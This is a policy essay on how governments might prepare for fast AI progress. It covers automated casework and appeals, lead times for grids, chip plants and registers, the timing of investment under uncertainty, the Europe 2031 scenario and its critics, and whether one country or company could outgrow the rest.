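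The office should also check a random sample of decisions. If 2% of decisions are wrong, a sample of 1,000 would contain about 20 errors, and the estimated error rate would usually fall between 1% and 3%. Software tends to repeat the same mistake, whereas officials' mistakes vary. The errors might include every self-employed applicant, so the office has to look at the error rate for each group as well as the average. Repeated errors are easier to correct, though, because once the office finds the faulty rule, it can recalculate every affected case, provided it has kept the records.

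An appeal has to reach a person who can see the whole file, knows why the software made the decision, and has the power to overturn it. The office should also not collect a disputed debt until the appeal is over. In Australia and the Netherlands, people had to pay while still trying to prove they owed nothing.

Catching errors before a decision goes out is cheaper than correcting them later. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) simulates such checks for SNAP, the American food benefit. From October 2027, states with payment error rates of 6% or more will have to pay part of the programme's cost. In the simulation, using a risk score alone to choose which cases staff should double-check cost about seven times as much as combining the score with AI that points to the suspected mistake. Checking a flagged item took five minutes, while searching one part of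 a file without a flag took ten. The simulation assumes that AI flags 80% of the errors visible in a file and that 80% of its flags are right, which nobody has yet tested in a real office. The AI also can't find income from a job the applicant never mentioned.

### The next queue

Faster decisions also send more cases to whoever handles them next. In 2025 the queue for a first decision on a British asylum claim fell by 46% to 49,000 applications, but the backlog of appeals almost doubled to 80,000, according to *The UK's asylum backlog* (Cuibus, Walsh and Sumption, 2026). The two queues together hardly shrank. The tribunals received about 63,000 new appeals and decided 26,000. At that rate, clearing the existing backlog would take three years even if no new appeals arrived.

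Asylum appeals rose because officials refused many more claims, not because of AI. The National Audit Office's *Four critical requirements needed for a fair, efficient asylum system* traces the rise to refusals made while the Home Office was clearing its backlog. But the AI tools the Home Office tested could save about an hour a case, and faster decisions would add to the appeals queue unless the tribunals also got more judges and lawyers.

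Before speeding up building permits, a ministry should check that the fire inspectors and the grid operator can handle more cases, and expand their capacity first if they can't.

### Staff and suppliers

The work on records, rules and tests needs people who can read a system's code, design a trial and tell a supplier that its product doesn't work. CFG lists hiring AI experts into government at close to industry pay among its six most urgent measures, because its other recommendations depend on that expertise. Agencies that oversee AI companies will want to hire the same people. Paying a few specialists more than senior civil servants can cause resentment, but consultants usually cost more and take what they have learned with them when they leave.

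An office needs experts in place before it buys anything, but it can share them with other offices. Britain ran AI trials under its Exemplars programme, including one that has summarised more than 150,000 meetings between probation officers and offenders. GDS's *What we learned from the Prime Minister's AI Exemplars programme* (2026) concludes that departments could run successful trials but were slow to expand them. Teams repeatedly had the same problems with data, procurement and proving the value of their tools, and several departments were doing similar work in parallel. The government now plans fewer, larger projects, with a central team working on the shared problems. That team could, for example, write one standard contract and one test procedure for every department.

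A supplier that runs an office's decisions is hard to replace, so the contract should give the office ownership of its rules, data and record of past decisions, and the right to test each new version of the software before it goes live. As with rented compute, the office should test each year that it could switch suppliers, in this case by running a few hundred old cases on another supplier's model. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) also recommends that national systems work with several providers.

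### How far to go

Supporters of more automation point out how badly many offices work now. Magesh and colleagues cite estimates that 44% of refusals of American food benefits are incorrect, and that the outcome of a claim can depend more on which official handles it than on the facts. In 2017, injured American veterans waited an average of five to seven years for their appeals, and an estimated 7% died while waiting. Software would treat identical cases identically and could answer at any hour. Citizens couldn't bribe it, though a corrupt official could change its rules or data.

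The United Arab Emirates has the most ambitious plan. It aims to use AI agents in half of government sectors, services and operations within two years, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting*. News On AIR's *UAE to shift 50% of government services to AI within two years* (2026) reports that the government will judge its federal bodies on how quickly they adopt AI. This is a poor measure because a body could score well by automating decisions it gets wrong. Measuring the number of days to a correct final decision, including appeals, would reward both speed and accuracy.

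Critics worry most about accountability. Britain doesn't tell asylum applicants when officials use AI tools on their cases, according to SOAS's *The use of AI in the UK asylum system*, so an applicant can't know to question a faulty AI summary. When a system makes a mistake, ministers can also blame the software, and its supplier can blame the data. A law can prevent some of this by making a named official responsible for each automated system and requiring government offices to tell people when they use one.

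Automation could also concentrate power. A government that needs thousands of officials to carry out an order depends on their cooperation, and some will object, leak documents or refuse. In 2017 Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, wrote to the head of her department explaining how Robodebt was producing false debts. Her managers didn't act on the warning, but the royal commission later used it as evidence. If software had done all the casework, there might have been nobody in her position. Rethink Priorities' *What do increasing AI capabilities mean for global health and development?* predicts that AI will strengthen governments whose institutions already work well, but warns that it could make authoritarian ones worse by lowering the cost of surveillance and making rulers less dependent on people's work.

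These objections apply much more to refusals, debts and policing than to renewals and payments, so a government can automate most of its routine approvals without first resolving them. For coercive decisions, slower handling by officials is reasonable because officials can refuse to carry out a decision they think is wrong.

### Automating before the records are ready

Poorer countries have more to gain from automation because they have fewer trained officials, but their records are often worse. Mark-Alexandre Doumba, Gabon's minister for the digital economy, warns against "premature automation". In *Developing economies should not rush AI automation*, Doumba (2026) says software that decides who gets a benefit will exclude people who are missing from the register. He would digitise records and connect government databases before automating any decisions, and set up appeals before the software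 starts refusing people. He is also concerned about jobs. About 12 million young Africans start looking for work each year and only 3 million find formal jobs, so cutting clerical posts would hurt more in Africa than in a country with an ageing workforce.

The Indian state of Telangana cancelled more than 1.8 million food ration cards between 2014 and 2019, partly based on software that combined government databases to identify households that seemed too well off. Reporters for Al Jazeera found in 2024 that the state had given people no notice. When the Supreme Court ordered officials to recheck the cancellations, at least 7.5% of those they rechecked turned out to be wrong. If the same share applied to all 1.8 million cards, about 135,000 households would have wrongly lost food aid, though people who asked for a recheck may not be typical.

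Waiting also does harm, since a family without a working benefits office goes without help. The World Bank's *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth* (2026) urges developing countries to act quickly, because AI could help them achieve in a decade what might otherwise take a century. It estimates that generative AI puts 4.5% of jobs at risk in low- and middle-income countries, compared with 14.2% in rich ones, which makes Doumba's worry about employment less pressing for now. But the World Bank also says the gains depend on closing gaps in electricity, internet access, skills and institutions, so its position is closer to Doumba's than the titles suggest.

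A country can quickly adopt tools that don't depend on complete registers, such as a chatbot that explains benefit rules to caseworkers, which needs only the rules. *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers* (Chen, Esposito and colleagues) reports that, in a randomised trial with 125 American caseworkers, such a tool improved the accuracy of their answers to hypothetical questions by an average of 40%. The company that built the chatbot ran the evaluation, and use declined over time in a real-world pilot, so another country would need to repeat the test.

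AI can also help build the registers by reading paper files. If it copied 5 million land records and got 98% right, 100,000 would be wrong. The land office could have two different models read each page and send a clerk only the pages on which they disagree. It could then give owners a year to check their entries before software uses them to settle a claim.

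## Putting the preparations in order

Most preparations include a wait that extra spending can't shorten, such as the year landowners are given to check a new land register. Some are cheap to start but slow to finish, while others are quick but expensive and soon out of date. A government with limited money and staff has to decide which to begin now and which to leave until the signs of a takeoff are clearer.

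### How long each preparation takes

Electricity has some of the longest waits. In the EU, a data centre waits two to ten years for a grid connection, with an average of seven to ten years in the main European hubs, such as Frankfurt and Dublin, according to the IEA's *Overcoming energy constraints is key to delivering on Europe's data centre goals* (2025). Euronews (2026), citing the think tank Interface, reports waits of up to 13 years in the most congested places. The wait for large gas turbines is more than five years, and for smaller ones 18 to 36 months, according to The Vanguard USA's *Oak Ridge report puts gas turbine waits past five years*. cash.ch's *Flugzeugtriebwerke für KI* ("Aircraft engines for AI") gives an average wait of six years in the United States. Renewable power plants take one to five years, but Tom's Hardware reports that work on transmission lines can take three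 to five times as long.

A chip plant takes 38 months to build in the United States, including permits and design, compared with 34 in Europe and 19 in Taiwan, according to Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much*. Permits and design account for 8 months of the gap between the United States and Taiwan. Construction accounts for the other 11, partly because American builders don't work around the clock. An advanced plant then needs another year or two to reach full production.

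The evidence for laws, registers and laboratories is thinner. The European Chips Act took 19 months from proposal to entry into force, and the AI Act took 39. In January 2009 India set up an authority to give every resident an identity number, and by April 2016 it had enrolled a billion people. A smaller country could go faster, but an automated office needs other registers too. The laboratory figure below is an estimate. It adds about a year for buying and testing equipment to the 20 months that an American research grant can take.

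| Preparation | Lead time | Source | Can it start at once? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid connection | 2 to 10 years in the EU | IEA | Yes, once there is a site |
| Power plant | Over 5 years for large gas turbines, 1 to 5 for renewables | The Vanguard USA, Tom's Hardware | Yes, alongside the grid connection |
| Data centre | 1 to 3.6 years to reach a gigawatt | Epoch AI | Yes, but it should finish when the power arrives |
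| Chip plant | 34 months in Europe, plus start-up | Tom's Hardware | Yes, while engineers train |
| Robot factory | 1 year in China, 2 or more in the West | Denain and Rivière | Yes, but gearboxes and safety rules should come first |
| Laboratory | 2 to 3 years | IFP, plus an estimate | Yes |
| Law | 19 to 39 months | Dates of the two EU acts | Yes, while offices test their software |
| Digital register | About 7 years | India's identity scheme | Yes, several registers at a time |
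| Skilled staff | Months to hire, about 4 years to train | CFG for hiring | Yes, before everything else |

These nine preparations would take about 35 years one after another, or seven if they all ran at once, assuming seven years for the grid connection and the register and middling values for the rest. In practice they compete for the same people, since a power line, a data centre and a robot factory all need high-voltage electricians. Hiring can also be slower than it looks. CFG credits Britain with recruiting former OpenAI and DeepMind staff to its AI Security Institute within months, but adds that a security clearance can take 6 to 18 months.

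### What to start first

The latest safe date to start a preparation is the date a country needs it minus its lead time. To have everything ready by January 2032, a country should start a two-year data centre in January 2030, a European chip plant in March 2029 and a five-year turbine order in January 2027. It should have applied for a seven-year grid connection in January 2025. If it starts everything in January 2027, the data centre will be ready in 2029 and the grid connection in 2034. At the recent rate of improvement, chips installed in 2029 would by 2034 do only about a fifth to a quarter as much work per watt as new ones.

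A government therefore does best to start with whatever takes longest and is useful regardless, and to delay whatever is quick or goes out of date quickly. Davidson's median estimate is that a takeoff in AI capability lasts about three years. A government that waited for clear signs of one could still convert a car plant to make robots or build a data centre where power was available, but it couldn't finish a new grid connection in a crowded area, a large gas plant or a national register. It has to start those on incomplete evidence.

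Many projects have a slow, cheap part and a quicker, expensive part, which a country can schedule separately. Equipment makes up more than 80% of the cost of a chip plant, according to Exyte's *Challenges and opportunities in semiconductor fab planning and construction*. A country could get the permits and put up the building for less than a fifth of the cost, then decide about the equipment. It would still have to order lithography machines early, because their maker can't meet demand. A country could build a data centre in the same order, buying the chips last.

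Reserving a place in a manufacturer's queue is another cheap early step. In July 2026, GE Vernova was already taking reservations for turbines to be delivered in 2031 (Martucci, 2026, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*). A country that buys a turbine and later decides it doesn't need it may recover much of its money by reselling it. According to cash.ch, well-maintained used turbines sell for $1.5 to $1.7 million per megawatt, or 60 to 85% of the price of new ones, which sell for $2 to $2.5 million. But prices are high because of demand from data centres, and a country would be most likely to sell after that demand had collapsed.

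Grid capacity is a safer purchase, although a country needs less of it than announced projects imply. The IEA estimates that planned European data centres add up to about 130% of today's installed capacity, but it expects capacity to grow by only 70% between 2024 and 2030. A country that built connections for every announced project might see only about half of them used by then. Faster connections have some commercial value even without a takeoff. The OECD's *Wired for power* (2026) cites IEA analysis suggesting that places with much faster grid connections could attract up to 20% more data-centre growth by 2030.

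### Twenty options for five futures

Deciding whether something is useful in any case requires a list of cases. CFG drew one up in its work on scenarios, which varies two things, according to Wolf (2025), in *Advanced AI Futures*: how fast AI progresses and how few actors control it. CFG's five futures are:

- Plateau, in which progress slows and AI spreads widely.
- Big AI, in which a few firms dominate.
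- Arms Race, in which the United States and China compete and neglect safety.
- Diplomacy, in which an accident or strong evidence of danger leads governments to cooperate.
- Takeoff, in which AI systems fully automate their own research and development.

CFG then collected more than forty possible policies, many of them from *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025). Seven staff members independently scored each policy from 1 to 3 for urgency, political feasibility and difficulty. They also judged how it would perform in each future, said how confident they were in recommending it, and picked their top ten policies. CFG kept the twenty that did well across the futures, giving extra weight to confidence and top-ten votes. CFG flagged a policy as potentially controversial if three or more evaluators saw serious risks in a particular future.

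CFG calls six of the twenty very urgent:

1. Unify the EU's capital markets, so that AI companies can raise money across borders.
2. Hire AI experts into government at close to industry pay.
3. Create special zones for data centres with fast permits.
4. Use AI to defend critical infrastructure against cyberattacks.
5. Fund research on making AI models harder to misuse.
6. Fund basic research on AI safety.

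These are sensible choices, but the scores are weaker evidence than they appear. CFG warns that they rely on judgement and are only indicative. The seven evaluators worked for the organisation that wrote the scenarios, and three of the six authors CFG lists had also co-written the main source of the policies. A group with shared assumptions can agree closely and still be wrong. The report also contradicts itself about which six policies can't wait. Its conclusion replaces the hiring of experts and the research on misuse with simpler digital regulation and Europe's leverage in the chip industry.

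Scoring each policy separately also misses how the policies depend on one another. CFG acknowledges this limit in its method, even though those dependencies are why it tells governments not to pick and choose. A government could test for them by asking evaluators to score small packages, such as a data-centre zone with and without the staff to run it.

Requiring a policy to work in every future also counts against policies that matter enormously in only one. Suppose one policy is worth 2 in each of the five futures, while another is worth 50 in a takeoff and nothing otherwise. If the futures are equally likely, the second policy is worth more on average, 10 compared with 2, but CFG's method would favour the first. None of CFG's twenty headings mentions robot factories, testing laboratories or automated casework.

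A government repeating the exercise could bring in more outsiders. The Centre for European Policy Studies gathered 21 experts and stakeholders to consider AI's effects on European innovation and jobs by 2045 (Kyosovska and Crichton Miller, 2026). The group built several scenarios, then worked backwards from the outcomes it wanted to the policies that would produce them. According to Manifund's *AI scenarios for EU policymakers*, CFG is also linking its scenarios to real-world indicators, which would help officials recognise which scenario was unfolding.

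### Acting now or waiting a year

A short calculation is enough to weigh a preparation by how likely it is to be needed. Suppose a preparation costs 10 and avoids a loss of 100 if a fast takeoff comes, which has probability p. Waiting a year would reveal whether a takeoff is coming, but starting then would avoid a loss of only 80.

Acting now is worth 100p − 10 on average, because the government always spends the 10. If it waits, it spends the 10 only if the takeoff is coming, so waiting is worth p × (80 − 10) = 70p. Acting now is better when 100p − 10 is more than 70p, or when p is above one third. At p = 0.5, acting now is worth 40 and waiting is worth 35. At p = 0.2, acting now is worth 10 and waiting is worth 14.

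In general, the government should act now if

p > C ÷ (C + D),

where C is the money it would waste if no takeoff came and D is the extra loss it avoids by starting a year earlier. In the example C is 10 and D is 20.

Many preparations have some value even without a takeoff, which reduces the waste. If a preparation costs 10 and would be worth 5 in an ordinary economy, C is 5 and the threshold falls to 5 ÷ 25, or 20%. The examples in this table are rough judgements.

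| Value without a takeoff | Act now if p is above | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | An assembly line that can make only humanoid robots |
| 5 | 20% | An automated testing laboratory |
| 8 | 9% | Standard transformers |
| 10 or more | Any probability | Accurate public registers |

Chips are different because the same performance usually gets cheaper. Suppose the chips would cost 7 next year instead of 10, and waiting would raise the loss by only 2. Waiting is then worth p × (98 − 7) = 91p, which is more than the 100p − 10 from buying now, even if the takeoff is certain. But the cost of renting chips rose during 2026. If the price stayed at 10, buying now would make sense when p was above 83%.

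The calculation optimistically assumes that a year's wait settles the matter. CFG describes a Dutch government study of AI that took three and a half years to write and didn't mention large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT. If the year has only an even chance of settling the matter, waiting is worth half of 70p plus half of (80p − 10), or 75p − 5, as long as p is above one eighth. Acting now is then better at any p above 20%.

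A government can also decide to wait year after year. If preparing now would avoid a loss of 100 and each year of delay reduces that by 20, preparing after three years avoids a loss of only 40. The scenario *Europe 2031* describes the same danger, with decisions that seem sensible one at a time but together leave Europe unprepared.

The largest uncertainty is p, the probability of a fast takeoff. Someone who puts it at 10% and someone who puts it at 40% would agree on registers and transformers but disagree on the robot assembly line. A government can therefore start most of the slow preparations without first settling how likely a fast takeoff is.

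### A five-year schedule

An imagined country of 20 million people has little compute and a strong machine industry. Five million people work in offices, and AI agents handling 100 tasks a day for each of them would need about 1 gigawatt. The country plans grid capacity for the full gigawatt but chips for only the first 100 megawatts. Half the capacity comes from a closed coal plant's grid connection and half from a new power line.

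The government puts the chance of a fast takeoff at 20% and starts in January 2027.

| Step | Start | Ready | Speed up if | Stop or shrink if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team of 50 specialists, who also time past projects | January 2027 | Mid-2027 | Ministries wait over a month for its help | No minister acts on its findings within a year |
| Rented compute from two providers | January 2027 | Spring 2027 | Users keep 80% of the hours busy | Half the hours stand idle for six months |
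| Data-centre site at the old coal plant | January 2027 | Mid-2029 | Customers pay deposits on half the capacity | Nobody has paid a deposit by mid-2028 |
| New power line | January 2027 | About 2034 | Customers reserve the whole first site | Less than half the first site is in use in 2031 |
| Registers, and a law on automated approvals | January 2027 | First registers and law by 2030 | Applications grow faster than decisions | Over 2% of sampled records are wrong, which should pause automatic decisions |
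| More training places for electricians and technicians | September 2027 | 2031 | Projects slip for lack of crews | Trainees can't find employers |
| Guaranteed orders for gearboxes, transformers and machine tools | Mid-2027 | 2029 | Customers wait over two years for delivery | Private buyers take less than half the output |
| Two automated laboratories and a hospital trial network | January 2028 | End of 2030 | Researchers wait over three months for a test | Robots stand idle half the time |
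| Chips for 100 megawatts | Mid-2028 | Mid-2029 | A foreign provider cuts back access | The date for power slips |
| Conversion of one car plant to make robots | Decision in 2029 | 2030 | Companies reorder robots without a subsidy | Robots still need frequent human help |

Much of this order depends on the country's machine industry. The country can't catch up with the largest data centres, because the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, a site that equalled the record today would have about a tenth of the record capacity in two years. Gearboxes, transformers and machine tools are scarce worldwide, and the country already knows how to make similar products. It could sell them abroad in an ordinary economy and use them at home in a takeoff.

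The chip order comes a year before the power arrives, because high-end memory takes one to two years to obtain, according to *The IEA Weighs in*. A full 100-megawatt site costs about $4.4 billion, and chips and other computing hardware make up about $3 billion of that. More than two-thirds of the spending can therefore wait until mid-2028, when the government will know how heavily the rented compute has been used.

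The car plant is converted last because robots are the least proven technology on the list and the conversion is quick. If the plant would be worth nothing without a takeoff, its threshold is 33%, above the government's estimate of 20%. The specialists should revise that estimate every year. One useful sign would be AI research reaching the point where Cunningham and colleagues think its feedback would sustain itself. For the car plant, a better sign is robots working whole shifts in ordinary factories without help.

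Ministers should agree on the warning signs before spending starts, and make one official responsible for checking each sign every quarter. Otherwise the people running a struggling project will usually find a reason to continue it. A sign should also have to last two quarters before it stops a project, because a fall in technology shares could scare off data-centre customers for a few months without changing the country's need for power.

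A government can stop a step without losing the work already done. If it halts the power line in 2031, it can keep the permits and the land along the route, which take years to obtain and cost little to hold. It could then restart by ordering cable and hiring crews, without repeating the public hearings.

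## What late preparation does to a takeoff

If a government pauses work on a power line for two years, the electricity arrives two years late, even if the project keeps its permits and land. The harm from the delay depends on whether AI keeps improving in the meantime and whether other countries have already overcome the same obstacle.

### Three effects of delay

Suppose AI could add a tenth of today's output to an economy every year for six years, a total gain of 60%. Obstacles could change that in three ways.

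| Effect | What happens | Gain after six years |
|---|---|---|
| Slower everywhere | Every industry gets half the possible gain each year | 30% |
| Uneven | Half the economy gets the full gain and the other half gets none | 30%, all of it in one half |
| Pent-up | Nothing changes for five years, then the obstacle disappears | Up to 60%, nearly all in the sixth year |

A takeoff that is slower everywhere gives people more time to adjust. An uneven one leaves some regions or countries far behind others. A pent-up takeoff, in which change is delayed and then comes quickly, is the easiest to misread. After five quiet years, a government may decide that AI doesn't matter much, and then have only one year to adjust.

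Some obstacles slow every country, such as the shortage of lithography machines and the years that clinical trials take. Political obstacles can slow some countries less than others, even when they appear to be shared. Leicht, in *The AI Takeoff Political Economy*, recalls that civilian nuclear reactors seemed unstoppable in the mid-1950s, but growth stalled in the United States after the Three Mile Island accident, and the Soviet Union grew wary after Chernobyl. France kept building and now gets most of its electricity from reactors.

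Uneven progress has the most evidence. China installs more than half the world's new industrial robots, and rivals of the United States have automated their ports while a dockworkers' union has blocked automation at American ports. Britain's share of world output grew eightfold during the industrial revolution, according to Tom Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025).

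The best evidence for pent-up gains is the growth of countries that adopted technology others had already developed. Japan and South Korea were far poorer than the United States in 1945 and now have almost the same output per person. But this took decades, as electrifying American factories did, because people had to build new plants. Gains come much faster when the obstacle is easy to remove. A laboratory that has 30,000 untested protein designs and receives 1,500 more a day could clear its backlog in 20 days by raising its capacity from 500 tests a day to 3,000. The successful designs would then have to wait for clinical trials.

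### The Europe 2031 story

Delay also hurts a country if others use the time to gain power over it. *Europe 2031*, a story published in June 2026 by a group of AI researchers, think-tank staff and investors, follows a European Commission official who can't persuade her superiors to take AI seriously.

| Year | What happens in the story | What it leads to |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | Europe has 5% of the world's AI compute and the United States has 80% | Europe has little to offer in return for access to the best models |
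| 2027 | A powerful model that anyone can download sets off a wave of ransomware attacks | Organisations that had switched to weaker European AI suffer most, and the US and China ban such models |
| 2028 | Washington makes the Netherlands stop selling ASML's older machines to China | Europe gets nothing in return |
| 2029 | Compute runs short, and the US rations advanced AI by country | American cloud companies halve most of Europe's allocation, and its growth falls behind |
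| 2030 | An American AI company buys struggling European carmakers and toolmakers | Their plants make robots for the new owner, unemployment rises and tax revenue shrinks |
| 2031 | Washington demands control of ASML | Europe must choose between American protection, China and isolation |

Europe 2031's *About* (2026) says that the story isn't meant as a prediction, and that the exact dates and events matter less than whether this kind of future is plausible. On 12 June, the day after publication, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two of its most advanced models. Anthropic switched both off for all customers, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Getting AI Wrong?*, points out that the story had placed a cut-off like this in 2029.

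Fortune (2026) reported that access to Fable 5 returned worldwide on 30 June, after what Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described as two weeks of work with Anthropic. Mythos 5 returned only to US-based organisations that the government had approved, according to Newsday. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Washington had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

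These events show that a government can cut off foreign customers overnight. They are weaker evidence for the rationing in the story, because the order was made for cybersecurity reasons, lasted 18 days and cut off American customers too. No country has yet had to sell its carmakers because it lacked AI. The later steps in the story depend on a long shortage of compute and on European firms being unable to manage with other models.

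### Kaltheuner's critique

Frederike Kaltheuner, an adviser to the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, published a long reply in July. She agrees that Europe has been too slow. But she argues that the authors' main proposal, a huge programme of data centres built with American cloud companies, makes sense only if five things are all true:

1. AI changes the economy as much as the industrial revolution did, within years, and people adopt it that quickly.
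2. The best models stay well ahead of the others.
3. The companies that own them, and their home countries, earn a great deal from them.
4. Countries that use the best models gain more than those using cheaper ones, even after paying for them.
5. Europe can compete in robotics and industrial AI.

If each premise were 80% likely and independent of the others, the chance of all five being true would be 33%. They aren't independent, since very fast progress would make a lasting lead more likely, so the real chance would be higher. The case for the data centres also doesn't depend on all five, because European users could benefit even if AI companies made little money, and robotics is largely a separate bet. The first, second and fourth premises matter most, and the chance of all three being true is 51% on the same assumptions.

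Kaltheuner's strongest evidence concerns the second premise. By Epoch AI's measure, the average gap between the leading models and those behind them shrank from between one and two years in 2023 and 2024 to three or four months. IFP estimates a longer gap of eight months for Chinese models. At the recent pace of software progress, eight months is a little under two doublings of software quality, which many businesses could tolerate. If automated research made progress ten times as fast, the same gap would be about 18 doublings. The premise depends on such a sharp acceleration, so Kaltheuner calls it a bet that the trend will break.

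She also objects that the story shows what a country loses by ignoring a real danger but not what it loses by preparing for one that never arrives. About two-thirds of the extra $1.5 trillion needed for the proposed 15% target would go on computing hardware that is out of date within a few years. Kaltheuner expects American companies to demand tax breaks and looser environmental rules, and worries that governments would bypass normal democratic procedures to move fast enough.

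Even if all the premises held, Europe would run its economy on American models in American-owned data centres. The companies that own them would set the prices and terms of use, and could refuse to let outsiders test the models. The authors want Europe to negotiate guarantees of access, but in their own story Washington halves Europe's allocation as a routine response to a shortage. Kaltheuner doubts that a promise would be kept once it became burdensome. The competition researcher Max von Thun agrees that the plan would deepen Europe's dependence. EuroStack, which campaigns for European digital infrastructure, says Europe has the money and technology to build its own data centres but has lacked enough customers for AI computing to justify them.

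*Europe 2031*'s authors have answered some of this. Co-author Daan Juijn says in Science|Business' *Europe 2031 scenario offers stark message about consequences of European inaction* that he would prefer European-owned data centres running on sustainable energy but no longer thinks them feasible in time. He sees American ones as a stopgap while Europe builds its own cloud industry. He has also rejected relying on ASML for leverage, according to a Bulgarian report on *Europe 2031*. *Europe 2031* covers only sovereignty because its authors think Europe can't reduce AI's other risks without power of its own.

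Juijn's answer leaves open how the arrangement would be kept temporary, which matters because customers who build their work around one provider find it hard to leave. Governments could use the contracts to make leaving easier, for example with a right to buy the data centre after ten years and a requirement that its chips can run other companies' models. If Washington cut off the American models, Europe would at least keep the buildings, the power and the chips, and could run models that anyone is allowed to download. Kaltheuner notes that nobody can recall such a model once it has been published.

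### Whether one country could outgrow the rest

Europe's position would be worse if an early lead kept growing. Countries have historically doubled their output about every 30 years, and when two countries grow at the same rate, their relative sizes stay the same. Davidson argues that this would change once AI and robots could do all the work, because a country could turn its output into more workers. He illustrates the idea with the formula

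Y(t) = Y₀ ÷ (1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is the country's starting output, t is the number of years and k is a constant. The growth rate at any time equals k times output, so a bigger economy grows faster. Suppose two countries that don't trade start with outputs of 60 and 40, and k is 1/600, so that the larger one begins by growing 10% a year.

| Years | Larger country | Smaller country | Larger country's share |
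|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 5 | 120 | 60 | 67% |
| 9 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 9.9 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

The formula gives infinite output in year 10, so physical limits would have to slow growth before then. The table also assumes that the countries share nothing, and most of the objections concern this assumption.

**Trade.** Countries that trade grow partly as one economy. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so if the rest traded among themselves, they would outgrow it. Davidson concludes that a country or bloc needs more than half of world output to pull away. The United States and its allies together already have more than that. Davidson thinks the United States alone might reach about 70% if it led in AI. Its output is now about a third of the rest of the world's, and if that ratio rose eightfold, as Britain's did, its share would be 73%.

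No country makes everything it needs. Without ASML, for example, the American chip industry would have to rediscover what that company learned over decades. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut output everywhere to a third of its previous level. He thinks a leading country might accept that, because it would soon recover if its output doubled every year or faster. On Binder's slower timetable, tripling output from today's level takes more than five years, which is a long time for voters to wait. Gradual separation would hurt less, but it would give other countries time to find substitutes.

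Davidson takes the objection about copying most seriously. Countries behind the leader can copy its discoveries, take its products apart or train their own AI on its models' answers. Most of the world's factories and workers are also outside the United States, so American AI companies would earn the most by helping foreign manufacturers, and the new robots would end up in countries such as Germany or Mexico. To prevent this, the US government would have to block sales that its own companies wanted to make.

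Davidson tentatively thinks the leading country could probably outgrow the rest, but only with a large, coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. He thinks the most likely version is that the United States and its allies extend their controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries. He also considers it possible that a small group seizes power in the United States. In either case, a leader that claimed most of the energy and materials in space could make a temporary advantage permanent.

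A single company could in theory do the same. Davidson imagines one with a nine-month monopoly on the best AI and $1 trillion of factories and machines, while the rest of the world has about $400 trillion. To overtake the rest of the world in that time, the company would have to double its stock every month, which would give it $512 trillion. If the stock doubled once a year, the company would have only $1.7 trillion when its monopoly ended. Davidson originally thought a company was unlikely to overtake the world this way, but later found it more plausible if software improved enormously first.

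### Whether authoritarian states would build faster

In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss whether an authoritarian state could lose the race to artificial general intelligence (AI that can do any intellectual job) and still achieve industrial dominance. Such a state can hold down consumption, clear land and ignore objections more easily than a democracy.

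In Binder's model, with half-year construction delays, investing 50% of output instead of 30% shortens the first doubling from 5.3 years to 4.3. But if the high-investment country takes a year to turn spending into working plants, its first doubling takes 5.8 years, so a democracy that invests 30% but builds in half a year would get there first. Authoritarian states can build faster, as China's factory times suggest, but a democracy can speed up its permitting without giving up elections.

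Wartime evidence is mixed as well. When the Second World War created sudden demand, American tank output grew about 4.5-fold a year and Soviet output about 1.9-fold, although the Soviet Union had been invaded. Democracies can expand industry very fast when voters accept the reason for it. An authoritarian state can also quickly build the wrong things. Many Chinese humanoid robots, for example, have gone to buyers who mostly want to show them off.

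Davidson and MacAskill suggest that a country whose economy is twice the size of its rival's could have the equivalent of a 30-year technological lead, enough for military dominance. This follows if the larger economy comes from better technology, since output has usually taken about 30 years to double. But a country that doubles its output with robots using today's methods would have twice as many factories without being 30 years ahead in radar or submarines. Its advantage would be in quantity, which still matters a great deal in a long war.

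### Countries with little to bargain with

Poorer countries could fall behind without anyone trying to exclude them. Leicht expects governments to keep the best models' files at home, limit exports of compute and guard military uses even more closely. He warns that countries that see no place for themselves might give up their independence to an AI power, or attack a rival before it gets stronger. He also thinks many people might try to move to the leading countries.

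New data centres are unlikely to fix this by themselves. The projects that Europe 2031 lists outside the United States, China and Europe total almost 24 gigawatts across six countries. India and Brazil account for about 7.5 gigawatts, the Gulf states, South Korea and Canada have the rest, and none are in Africa. If Europe attracted more chips, some would come from these countries' share.

Early in a takeoff, poorer countries would still have workers, land and minerals that AI companies need. Davidson's argument about Germany applies to them too. If several AI companies compete to advise a copper mine in Zambia, the mine can keep most of the gain, whereas a single supplier could charge almost as much as its advice was worth. A poorer country can prepare by keeping its contracts short, refusing exclusive deals and joining with its neighbours to negotiate. It should also tax mineral exports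 well before robots reduce the value of its labour.

### Public consent

Domestic opposition can defeat any of these strategies. In 2024 a plan to automate American ports looked possible for about two months before the dockworkers' union stopped it. Leicht expects AI to threaten office workers, who are richer, more numerous and more visible than dockworkers. He argues that governments need to offer them something specific, because promises that the whole economy will benefit won't persuade someone who is about to lose a job.

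Paying for that is hard because many governments raise much of their revenue from wages. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a worker earning €40,000 pays €12,000 in income tax and social contributions, and the employer replaces the worker with AI that costs €10,000 a year. Profit rises by €30,000, and a 25% tax on it brings in €7,500. If the worker receives €20,000 a year in benefits, the state is €24,500 a year worse off, or €24.5 billion for a million such workers. If the worker instead loses the job because a foreign competitor drives the firm out of business, the state loses at least €32,000 a year per worker.

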